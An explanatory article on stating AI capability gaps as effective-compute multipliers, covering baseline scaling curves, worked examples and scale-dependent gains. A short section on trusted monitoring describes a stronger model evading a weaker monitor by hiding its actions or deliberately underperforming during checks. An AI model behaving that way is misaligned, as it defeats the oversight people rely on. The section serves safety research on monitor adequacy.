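# Measuring capability gaps between AI systems as effective-compute multipliers

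## What it means to state a capability gap in units of training compute

An effective-compute multiplier expresses how much more capable one AI system is than another as a factor of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If a new system performs as well as an older model would have with five times the training compute, its multiplier over the older model is 5. Researchers use the multiplier to track progress in training methods, and AI companies have written it into their safety policies. It is also a natural candidate for measuring how much stronger a system can be than the one checking it before the checks become unreliable.

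### Why test scores need a common unit

Researchers mostly compare AI systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The scores are easy to read, but gains on different benchmarks can't be compared directly because each test has its own units and its own mix of easy and hard items. For example, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how ten percent more accuracy on a mathematics benchmark compares with ten percent more on a multiple-choice knowledge test, or with ten percent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word).

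Points are not equal even within a single test. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Both are five-point gains, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold, while the second does not quite halve them. Later points can also be easier to gain than earlier ones. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a video game, StarPilot, in which a player earns one point per enemy destroyed and a bonus of ten for reaching the end of the level. Scoring 5 or 10 takes some ability to aim and dodge, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little additional skill.

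A benchmark also can't distinguish between models that all score near the bottom or near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first GPT model and its substantially more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on the very hard FrontierMath problems, and that two recent reasoning models would probably both get near-perfect scores on the older WinoGrande test. The paper therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one statistical scale. The scale puts models in a sensible order, but the paper concedes that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. A quantity of training compute at least refers to something a developer can buy.

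### From scores to compute

Training compute can serve as a unit because performance follows it fairly regularly. The measured relations between the two are called scaling laws, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes as correlations between a model's training compute and its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Lower loss tends to go with better results on tasks people care about. For a sense of scale, the same paper notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

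In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, supposes that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. These three points lie on a baseline curve, which relates training compute to performance for one fixed training method. If a better method reaches 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million, Amodei calls the improvement a 2x "compute multiplier". He measures in dollars and includes gains from better hardware, whereas a multiplier measured in FLOP excludes the price and speed of chips.

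Raw training compute is a poor measure of the capability gap between two systems, because systems with nearly the same amount can differ a great deal. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, the second of which had additional reasoning training and more time to reason before answering. The extra compute was small, so a ratio of raw FLOP would put the two models almost level, but o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a hard mathematics set, compared with 50%.

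Effective compute repairs this. It is the training compute that the baseline method would need in order to reach a given system's performance, whatever the system in fact consumed. Write p(C) for the baseline curve, the score that the baseline method reaches with training compute C. A system that scores s then has effective compute p⁻¹(s), the value of C at which the curve passes through s. For two systems A and B, with scores s_A and s_B on the same tasks, the effective-compute multiplier is

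M = p⁻¹(s_A) / p⁻¹(s_B).

Stating a capability gap in units of training compute means measuring it horizontally instead of vertically on a graph of score against compute. In Amodei's invented example, the score rises 20 points for every tenfold increase in spending, so a ten-point lead corresponds to a factor of 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. On a test where the same method gains only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same ten-point lead would correspond to a factor of 10^(10/5), or 100.

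The formula requires a curve that keeps rising, so that each score corresponds to one amount of compute. Where the curve is nearly flat, a trivial difference in score becomes an enormous ratio of compute. If a system scores higher than the baseline method ever could, p⁻¹(s) does not exist. Hernandez and Brown note that some comparisons yield an astronomical number without much meaning, and they recommend studying the whole scaling curve in those cases. Multipliers on the same curve can be multiplied together, so if A is 5 times ahead of B and B is 3 times ahead of C, then A is 15 times ahead of C.

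The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses the benefit of one improvement as a multiplier on training compute. To calculate it, Davidson and colleagues measure the performance of a model with training compute C, both with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the training compute at which the unimproved model would have reached the higher score. The gain is C′/C. In their toy example, the enhanced model performs like an unenhanced one with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5.

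Gains from separate improvements cannot reliably be multiplied together, unlike multipliers along one curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several changes to language-model training one at a time and then all together. The product of the individual gains was about 22, but the measured combined gain was about 8.

Davidson and colleagues state explicitly that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute. Extra training tends to help across many tasks, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic.

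### Where the unit came from

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, took the idea from computer science, where people compare sorting algorithms by how much computation each needs to produce the same sorted list. For neural networks, they used the same result each time, which was to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then counted the operations each of a series of later designs needed to reach that level.

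By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip hardware, would have given only an elevenfold improvement over the same period.

The estimate of 44 is sensitive to training choices. Hernandez and Brown calculate that it would have been 30 if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when the model had already reached 99.6% of its final accuracy. Changing the newer models' learning-rate schedules often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought that 44 probably understates progress in image recognition, because it leaves out whatever made AlexNet's performance possible.

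Their paper also contains an early definition of effective compute. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but no new ideas, until those models reached the capabilities of 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years. They multiplied this by a 25-fold efficiency gain through 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They marked the estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work. That caution is reasonable, because the estimate applies a gain measured on one image task, at a 2012 level of performance, to the largest systems of 2018.

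Hilton and colleagues adopted the unit for a different reason. They wanted scaling laws for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, but scores in games such as StarPilot rose too unevenly to show any. So they replaced a system's score with its "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model in a chosen family, whatever its size, reaches the same average score. This is the same quantity as p⁻¹(s). When performance is plotted this way, the family's most efficient models fall on a straight line by definition, and other regularities become visible, such as how the best model size grows with the compute budget.

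Because this measure equals compute by construction, its straight line cannot be used to predict what score the next tenfold increase will bring. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this criticism and instead uses a variant of the Elo rating, a logarithmic score of playing strength used in chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In that study, the rating rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, steadily enough to extrapolate over up to two orders of magnitude.

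Davidson and colleagues applied the same unit to post-training enhancements, the techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and cited intrinsic performance as a similar approach. These enhancements include fine-tuning (a further round of training that uses much less compute), prompting, tools, and scaffolding, which is software that structures a model's steps, memory and calls to copies of itself. They searched published results, without running experiments, for cases in which an enhanced model beat a larger model without the enhancement, which usually gives a lower bound on the gain. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and many by more than 20. They place more confidence in the overall picture than in any single figure, which seems right for a survey of other people's results.

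Gundlach and colleagues have since generalized the single multiplier to a function of compute, f(C). A new method using compute C/f(C) matches an old method using compute C, so any quoted multiplier is the value of f at one chosen amount of compute.

The same terms are also used for quantities that are not training compute and cannot go into the formula above. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a compute multiplier of 2.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The model designed machine-learning experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, and the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much processor time on experiments as the model did to reach the same result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" for the amount of research that a fixed stock of hardware supplies when it runs AI models, counted in researcher-equivalents.

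### Trusted monitoring and the size of the gap

One use for the unit comes from work on supervising AI systems that may not be safe. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that its developers believe to be safe checks the work of a stronger one that they do not fully trust. As *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes it, the monitor gives each output a suspicion score, and people audit the most suspicious ones. This can fail when the stronger model is much more capable than its monitor, because it can hide what it is doing or deliberately underperform during checks to conceal its abilities.

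A developer would like to know early how large a capability gap a monitor can handle. The developer can't measure a model's abilities before training it, but does know the planned compute and has some idea of how much the training method has improved. If a monitor were known to work on systems with up to K times its effective compute, the developer could work out before a training run whether the current monitor will still be adequate.

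Existing measurements use a different scale, Elo points. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises earlier research that modelled oversight as a contest and found that it succeeded less than 52% of the time when the stronger system was 400 points ahead. (In chess, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points out of eleven.) Converting such a result into a statement about K requires knowing how Elo rises with training compute. Hilton and colleagues cite work on board games such as Hex in which this relation is regular within a certain range. That is encouraging, but playing Hex is very different from reading another model's code for signs of sabotage, as a language model would have to do.

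### What to state along with a multiplier

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Larsen complains that people who use effective compute often leave out the benchmark, scale or date they have in mind. He would mostly prefer plain benchmark scores. He is probably right when a single test serves a single purpose, but plain scores bring back the problem of comparing one test with another. Anyone who uses a multiplier can address his complaint by stating it in full, for example: "On benchmark T, at around 10²⁵ FLOP, system A scores what training method R would score with five times the compute that R needs to match system B. Both systems had the same prompts and tools, and one attempt per question."

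- The tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the training compute on instruction-following, and nothing at all on many other language benchmarks.
- The baseline, meaning the exact training method behind the curve. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same run of improvements can look like exponential progress against one reference method and like no progress against another.
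- The scale. When they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one.
- The elicitation, which is the effort that went into bringing out each system's best performance. Ho and colleagues warn that scores depend heavily on the prompt and the scaffold, and much of the published data they drew on does not hold the scaffold constant from one model to the next.
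- The inference budget, or how much computation each system could spend while answering. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that capabilities improve with longer reasoning as well as with more training. Some of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed made each answer about 100 times more expensive to produce, and a multiplier that omits this credits the model with what the extra computation bought.

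## Fitting the baseline curve and reading off a multiplier

An effective-compute multiplier is only as reliable as the baseline curve behind it. Calculating one requires choosing tasks and a family of baseline models, training and testing models of several sizes from that family, fitting a curve through their scores, finding the compute at which the curve reaches each system's score, and estimating the uncertainty in the resulting ratio.

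To evaluate a single improvement, Davidson and colleagues score a plain model trained with compute C, then score a model that has the same training compute plus the improvement. They estimate the compute C′ at which a plain model would match the second score, and divide C′ by C. All the training should use compute as efficiently as possible.

Estimating C′ is the hard part, because usually nobody has trained a plain model with exactly that score. Davidson and colleagues therefore often settled for a lower bound, which they could get without fitting a curve by finding a small improved model that beat a larger plain one. One example is Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM with further training on mathematical and scientific text. On MATH, a set of school mathematics problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 14.1%. Plain PaLM with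 540 billion parameters solved 8.8%, and had taken about 67 times as much compute to train. The further training was therefore worth more than a 67-fold increase in compute.

If the small improved model falls just short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio of their compute as a rough point estimate. Their stated rule is to fit a curve only when they have plain models at three or more scales and a simple curve passes close to them, though some of their estimates use only two scales. When a benchmark had results for several pairs of models, they generally kept the highest figure. This makes sense if the figures are true lower bounds, because the highest is the most informative. But when scores are noisy, the highest figure is also the most likely to be inflated by chance.

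### Choosing the tasks and the score

Loss is the easiest score to fit because it falls smoothly as compute grows and, unlike multiple-choice accuracy, has no floor set by guessing. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a curve to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and correctly predicted the loss of a run with eight times the largest budget.

Few people care about loss for its own sake, and comparisons based on it depend on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language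 Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can substantially shift task scores without any change in the compute spent on initial training, so a curve drawn from the loss of models that haven't been fine-tuned may misplace a fine-tuned system.

Task accuracy is closer to what people want to know than loss is, but it is less predictable. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. Small details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Since a multiplier requires a curve that keeps rising, anyone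 using accuracy should plot the baseline scores for each task before fitting a curve.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to screen benchmarks. It measures noise by how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters, accuracy on the ARC Challenge science questions ranged over 1.7 points. Across 30 benchmarks, predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models tended to have larger errors on the noisier benchmarks, and noise accounted for about 43% of the variation in error. Scoring a model on the probability it gives to the right text, instead of on whether its answer is right, generally made benchmarks more reliable.

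Their measure of signal is the spread of scores among models with similar training compute, which suits a developer choosing between datasets. For a multiplier, how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute is more relevant. A noisy benchmark on which scores rise steeply can give a better multiplier than a less noisy one on which they barely change.

With a single benchmark, everyone knows what the number refers to. Averaging several benchmarks reduces noise and the influence of any one odd test, but the result then depends on the weights. To measure a specific ability, such as finding flaws in code, a few tests of that ability are better than a broad average.

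### Training the baseline models

As far as possible, the baseline models should differ only in training compute. Each should also be compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of its compute between model size and training text would have given a better result. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter.

PaLM is far from this. Google trained all three sizes on 780 billion tokens, or about 98 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.4 for the 540-billion-parameter model. The largest model therefore scores lower than it could have with the same compute, which makes the baseline curve too flat and multipliers too large. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated some of their estimates. They also note that the bias is in the opposite direction when the smaller model is trained on too much text for its size, as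 the 8-billion-parameter PaLM was by this rule, so the two errors partly offset each other.

Undertraining also weakens the lower bound from Minerva. A compute-optimal model with PaLM 540B's budget would have scored higher than 8.8% on MATH. If it had scored above 14.1%, the true gain would have been less than 67.

There is a partial repair for families like this. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy Q to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

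−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here A, B, α and β are constants fitted for each benchmark. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the fitted constants let us calculate the best split between N and D for any compute budget and use the resulting scores as the baseline. On runs held out of the fit, including the largest, the predictions were off by 6.4% of the score on average. But fitting the constants requires models with many different combinations of N and D, so PaLM's three sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, would not be enough.

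Two models are too few, because a line fits any two points perfectly. Davidson and colleagues had this problem when they made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason step by step. They had scores for plain models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On Aqua, a mathematics test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean the prompting made the model twenty times worse. But the prompting had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, and they dismiss the estimate as meaningless. On the other seven tests the gain was between 1.2 and 2, compared with 9 or more on several tests with PaLM. They attribute the difference partly to PaLM's undertraining and partly to the new tests involving less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

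Researchers can avoid most of these problems by training the baseline specially, but this limits them to small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes controlled experiments of this kind on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters, with compute per training step held constant within each size. Such results may not hold for large models because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, many multipliers change with scale.

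### Fitting the curve

The simplest curve is log-linear, in which the score rises by a fixed number of points, b, for every tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier between systems A and B is then

M = 10^((s_A − s_B)/b).

A straight line has one slope to estimate and is easy to check by hand. It is often good enough over a narrow range in the middle of a test, but it can't be right everywhere because it eventually passes below 0% and above 100%.

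Accuracy on a test more often follows an S, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, get this shape from a short formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

They fitted it to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Solving for C and taking the ratio for two systems makes A cancel:

M = (ln Q_B / ln Q_A)^(1/α).

Only the exponent α has to come from the baseline models. Before the fit, accuracy on multiple-choice tests is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If guessing gives 25%, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. Runs less than five points above guessing are also left out, because their scores vary too much to help the fit.

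Krajewski and colleagues fitted such a curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was about half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8k, a set of mathematical word problems. A more flexible curve with a bend had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. Because the results are so close, it makes sense to fit both curves and see whether the multiplier changes.

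An error of e points multiplies or divides a log-linear estimate by 10^(e/b), where b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. If scores rise 20 points per tenfold increase, a two-point error changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.3, which hardly matters, but if they rise only 4 points, the same error changes it by a factor of about 3.

Other researchers fit two curves, one from compute to a loss measured on the task and another from that loss to accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, for the second, because accuracy rises from random guessing toward 100% as loss falls. One advantage is that every checkpoint of every small model supplies a data point, about 1,400 in that study. Krajewski and colleagues object that errors in the two fits compound, and in their comparison the direct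 fit extrapolated better. The two-curve approach can still work. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, the task score of the larger run also landed on the predicted curve. The direct fit is still simpler for computing a multiplier, because only one curve has to be inverted.

These successes involve one family of models and extrapolation by less than a factor of ten. Krajewski and colleagues mention that OpenAI extrapolated further, forecasting GPT-4's results on a coding test from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge, because different tasks follow different curves. Lourie and colleagues' 39% figure supports this. A multiplier deserves some trust if it is read from within the range of the baseline models, on a task where their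 scores rise steadily. A multiplier read from beyond about ten times the largest baseline model's compute needs its own evidence.

### A worked example

Davidson and colleagues' estimate for process-based feedback illustrates the whole calculation with three numbers. The scores come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which trained verifiers, models that rate candidate solutions to MATH problems. One kind of verifier learns only whether the whole solution succeeded, while the other gets feedback on each step of the reasoning. A verifier's score is the share of problems solved when it picks the solution it rates highest from many candidates.

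At the smaller of two scales, feedback on each step raised the score by about 8 points over the better of two outcome-based verifiers, which scored 52%. With about 200 times as much pretraining compute, an outcome-based verifier reached 72%, a gain of 20 points. On a log-linear curve, 8 points are 8/20 of the way from one budget to the other, so the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The slope here is 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the extra compute had added 18 points instead of 20, the multiplier would be 10.5. With 15 points it would be 17, and with 22 it would be 6.9. The same percentage error in the slope changes larger multipliers more. A slope 10% flatter raises the multiplier M to the power 1/0.9, which turns 8 into about 10 but one million into nearly five million.

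The choice of curve matters less in this case because the score being converted, 60%, lies between the two baseline scores, 52% and 72%, where reasonable curves differ little. Krajewski and colleagues' formula, drawn through the baseline scores, gives a multiplier of 6.7, and a standard sigmoid gives 7.4.

Sampling error matters more. Lightman and colleagues tested on 500 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors in the three scores were independent, a 95% interval for the multiplier would run from about 2 to about 34. That is probably somewhat too wide, because all the models were tested on the same problems and their errors partly cancel. A more careful interval would come from resampling the problems with replacement many times and repeating the entire calculation for each sample. It should also account for the variation between checkpoints. With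 more baseline models, one would also refit the curve leaving out each model in turn.

An interval of this kind does not account for the error introduced when the two ends of the baseline are not comparable. The small verifier, which scored 52%, was trained on labels from a larger verifier, while the large one, which scored 72%, was usually trained on automatically checked final answers. Lightman and colleagues found that labels from a larger verifier worked noticeably better at the small scale. With equally good labels, the large verifier might have scored above 72%, which would make the multiplier lower than 8. These data support an estimate of about 8, probably between 2 and 30.

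### When the baseline hardly rises

Davidson and colleagues also fitted log-linear curves to the PaLM scores and read off multipliers for Minerva. On MATH, the further training gave a multiplier of 1,700. Adding majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, raised it to 1,200,000. They call some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear curve is the cause.

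The scores published by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, show where the number comes from. Davidson and colleagues appear to have used the 8-billion-parameter model, since its scores come close to reproducing their figures for the combination with voting:

| Benchmark | Plain PaLM, from 8B to 540B | Minerva 8B with voting | Gain over plain 8B | Estimated multiplier |
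|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% to 8.8% | 25.4% | 23.9 points | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 1.5% to 7.1% | 12.5% | 11.0 points | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 22.0% to 58.7% | 43.4% | 21.4 points | 12 |
| GSM8k | 4.1% to 56.5% | 28.4% | 24.3 points | 6 |

Minerva gained about 24 points on both MATH and GSM8k, but its multiplier on MATH is 200,000 times its multiplier on GSM8k, mostly because plain PaLM gained so little on MATH from more compute. Between its smallest and largest models, PaLM improved by 52 points on GSM8k and only 7 on MATH. The MATH improvement works out to about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 24 points at that rate takes six tenfold increases, or a multiplier of around a million.

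The estimate of a million also depends on the curve's shape far outside the data. No plain PaLM model scored above 8.8%, but the calculation extends the curve to 25.4%. Krajewski and colleagues' formula, drawn through PaLM's smallest and largest models, gives a multiplier of about 5,500, and a standard sigmoid through the same models gives about 1,200. In the process-feedback example, switching curves in the same way changed the multiplier by less than a quarter. When reasonable curves give multipliers that differ by a factor of a thousand, it is best to report the lower bound. For MATH, that is the factor of 67 from the direct comparison of models, reported with the warning about undertraining.

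The problem returns near the top of a test, where the baseline has little left to gain. On the curve fitted to the process-feedback scores with Krajewski and colleagues' formula, going from 60% to 61% takes 1.3 times the compute, while going from 97% to 98% takes about 24 times. A one-point difference at that level can easily come from noise or a handful of mislabelled questions. Krajewski and colleagues give a version of their formula with a ceiling below 100% for tests with faulty answers, but the ceiling must also be estimated, and small changes in it greatly affect multipliers near the top, so a harder test is usually the better solution.

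The combined multiplier for the benchmarks in the table can depend heavily on how they are weighted. The geometric mean of the four multipliers is about 670. Averaging the four scores first and drawing a log-linear curve through the averages for PaLM's smallest and largest models gives about 28. The second method avoids extrapolation, because Minerva's average of 27.4% is below the 32.8% of PaLM 540B. However, its result depends mostly on GSM8k and MMLU-STEM, because PaLM improved most on those tests. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the tests and their weights.

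Choosing benchmarks that make a method look good produces the same distortion without anyone noticing. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers may report the tests on which their technique does best, and are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it favors the technique. The highest published multipliers may therefore come from tests on which extra compute helps unusually little. Choosing the tests before seeing any results prevents this. For results already published, a reader can check how many points the plain models gained per tenfold increase in compute, and whether the improved system's score lies within the range of the plain models' scores.

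## Why the multiplier changes with scale and with the choice of baseline

A training method has a single multiplier only if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. The hypothetical method in Amodei's example halves the compute needed to reach both scores, so its curve on a plot of score against log compute is the old method's curve shifted left. Real methods often have curves of different steepness, so the horizontal distance between them, and therefore the multiplier, depends on where it is measured.

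### The multiplier as a function of compute

As training compute grows, a language model's loss falls toward a floor that no method can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above this floor, called the reducible loss, roughly follows a power law. Suppose that with compute C, the old method has a reducible loss of a·C^(−α) and the new method has b·C^(−β). A larger α or β means the reducible loss falls faster as compute grows.

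Call f(C) the saving. As before, the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method at compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives

b·(C/f(C))^(−β) = a·C^(−α),

and solving for the saving gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the saving is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the saving grows with compute. If it has the smaller one, the saving shrinks and eventually falls below 1, after which the new method is worse. An improvement whose multiplier changes with training compute is a scale-dependent gain.

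One can also start from a model trained by the new method with compute C, and ask how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. Call this the catch-up factor, g(C). Now a·(g(C)·C)^(−α) = b·C^(−β), so

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

The two formulas give g(C) = f(C)^(β/α), so the saving and the catch-up factor are equal when the exponents are equal, but can differ widely otherwise. If β is 1.4 times α, a saving of 100 corresponds to a catch-up factor of about 630. Both are horizontal distances between the same two curves, but the catch-up factor is measured at the lower loss that the new method reaches with compute C, where the curves are further apart.

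Published multipliers include both savings and catch-up factors. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 44 is a saving, because the target was the older system's performance. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain is a catch-up factor.

The choice of baseline matters for a similar reason. Suppose two systems have reducible losses L_A and L_B. On a baseline curve with exponent α, the effective-compute multiplier between them is

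M = (L_B / L_A)^(1/α).

The constant a cancels, so an inefficient baseline with the same exponent α gives the same multiplier M. But a baseline with exponent β would give M^(α/β) instead of M. A flatter baseline therefore makes the gap appear larger, as with the PaLM models.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested how much this matters for language models. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by 1.44. Changing where the network normalizes its internal values gave the largest reduction,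 a factor of 1.87. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

Together with the move from the LSTM, these changes produced the combined 8-fold gain mentioned earlier, which is an approximate figure. Including published estimates for three untested improvements raises the gain to about 76-fold. These are better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and the "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only part of the network. The best-known estimate of progress over the same period was 22,000-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

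They then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. They subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted power laws to the remaining, reducible loss. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for a modern one, so the newer components barely changed it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as loss fell: the two values given earlier, 7.9 and 29, correspond to reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5.

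Putting their rounded coefficients for the LSTM and the modern Transformer into the formulas above gives the following values. The last two rows are far beyond the scale of the models they trained.

| Training compute C (FLOP) | Saving f(C) | Catch-up factor g(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 360 | 3,600 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 1.9 and the catch-up factor by 2.4. The two fitted lines cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better design. With these exponents, the choice of baseline has an equally large effect. Two systems 100 times apart on the modern Transformer's curve are about 600 times apart on the LSTM's. A rule that a monitor can oversee systems up to K times ahead of it would therefore need a different K for each baseline.

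The other large scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify comes from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. An influential rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling after its first author, put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and named a model built this way Chinchilla. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction yields almost no gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake may have lasted so long because it made little difference until training runs became very large. The calculation assumes that developers followed the two rules, which Gundlach and colleagues concede is unclear for many models.

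### Growth that depends on the reference method

Gundlach and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how the choice of baseline affects a measured rate of progress. Every year, a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with the same recipe and exponentially growing compute. The multiplier rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at 2 when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the growth rate is 0%.

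The 63% is correct, because an LSTM would need ever more compute to keep up with a Transformer. But nobody in the example has invented anything, and a developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing from a widening gap over a design that nobody would train at that size. Extrapolating the 63% to forecast new ideas would therefore be a mistake.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, disputes the constant factor of 2. It cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts over dense Transformers also grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but either would make the growth rate against dense Transformers positive. The argument still holds if the baseline is the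 mixture-of-experts recipe itself, because the multiplier is then always 1.

For the same reason, progress along the historical path differs from progress at a fixed compute budget. Using figures from the 2025 version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a multiplier of 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did historically, with one of 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A laboratory with a small budget would have seen only the 155-fold improvement, most of it from one change, the switch to Transformers.

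### How large was past progress?

The figure of 22,000 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits one scaling law to results for 231 language models on three standard collections of text, without experiments on separate innovations. It assumes that parameters and data become more productive at a constant exponential rate each year. In its preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a rate like this over 2014 to 2023 gives about 22,000.

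Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and because some innovations may work only at large scale while others stop working there. Their preferred equation can't represent such changes, since it uses the same exponents for every year and every design. It puts the Transformer's advantage at 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 6.6 at 10²² FLOP, almost the same despite a thousandfold difference in compute. Versions with changing exponents fitted the data nearly as well, so the historical data alone can't show whether the exponents changed.

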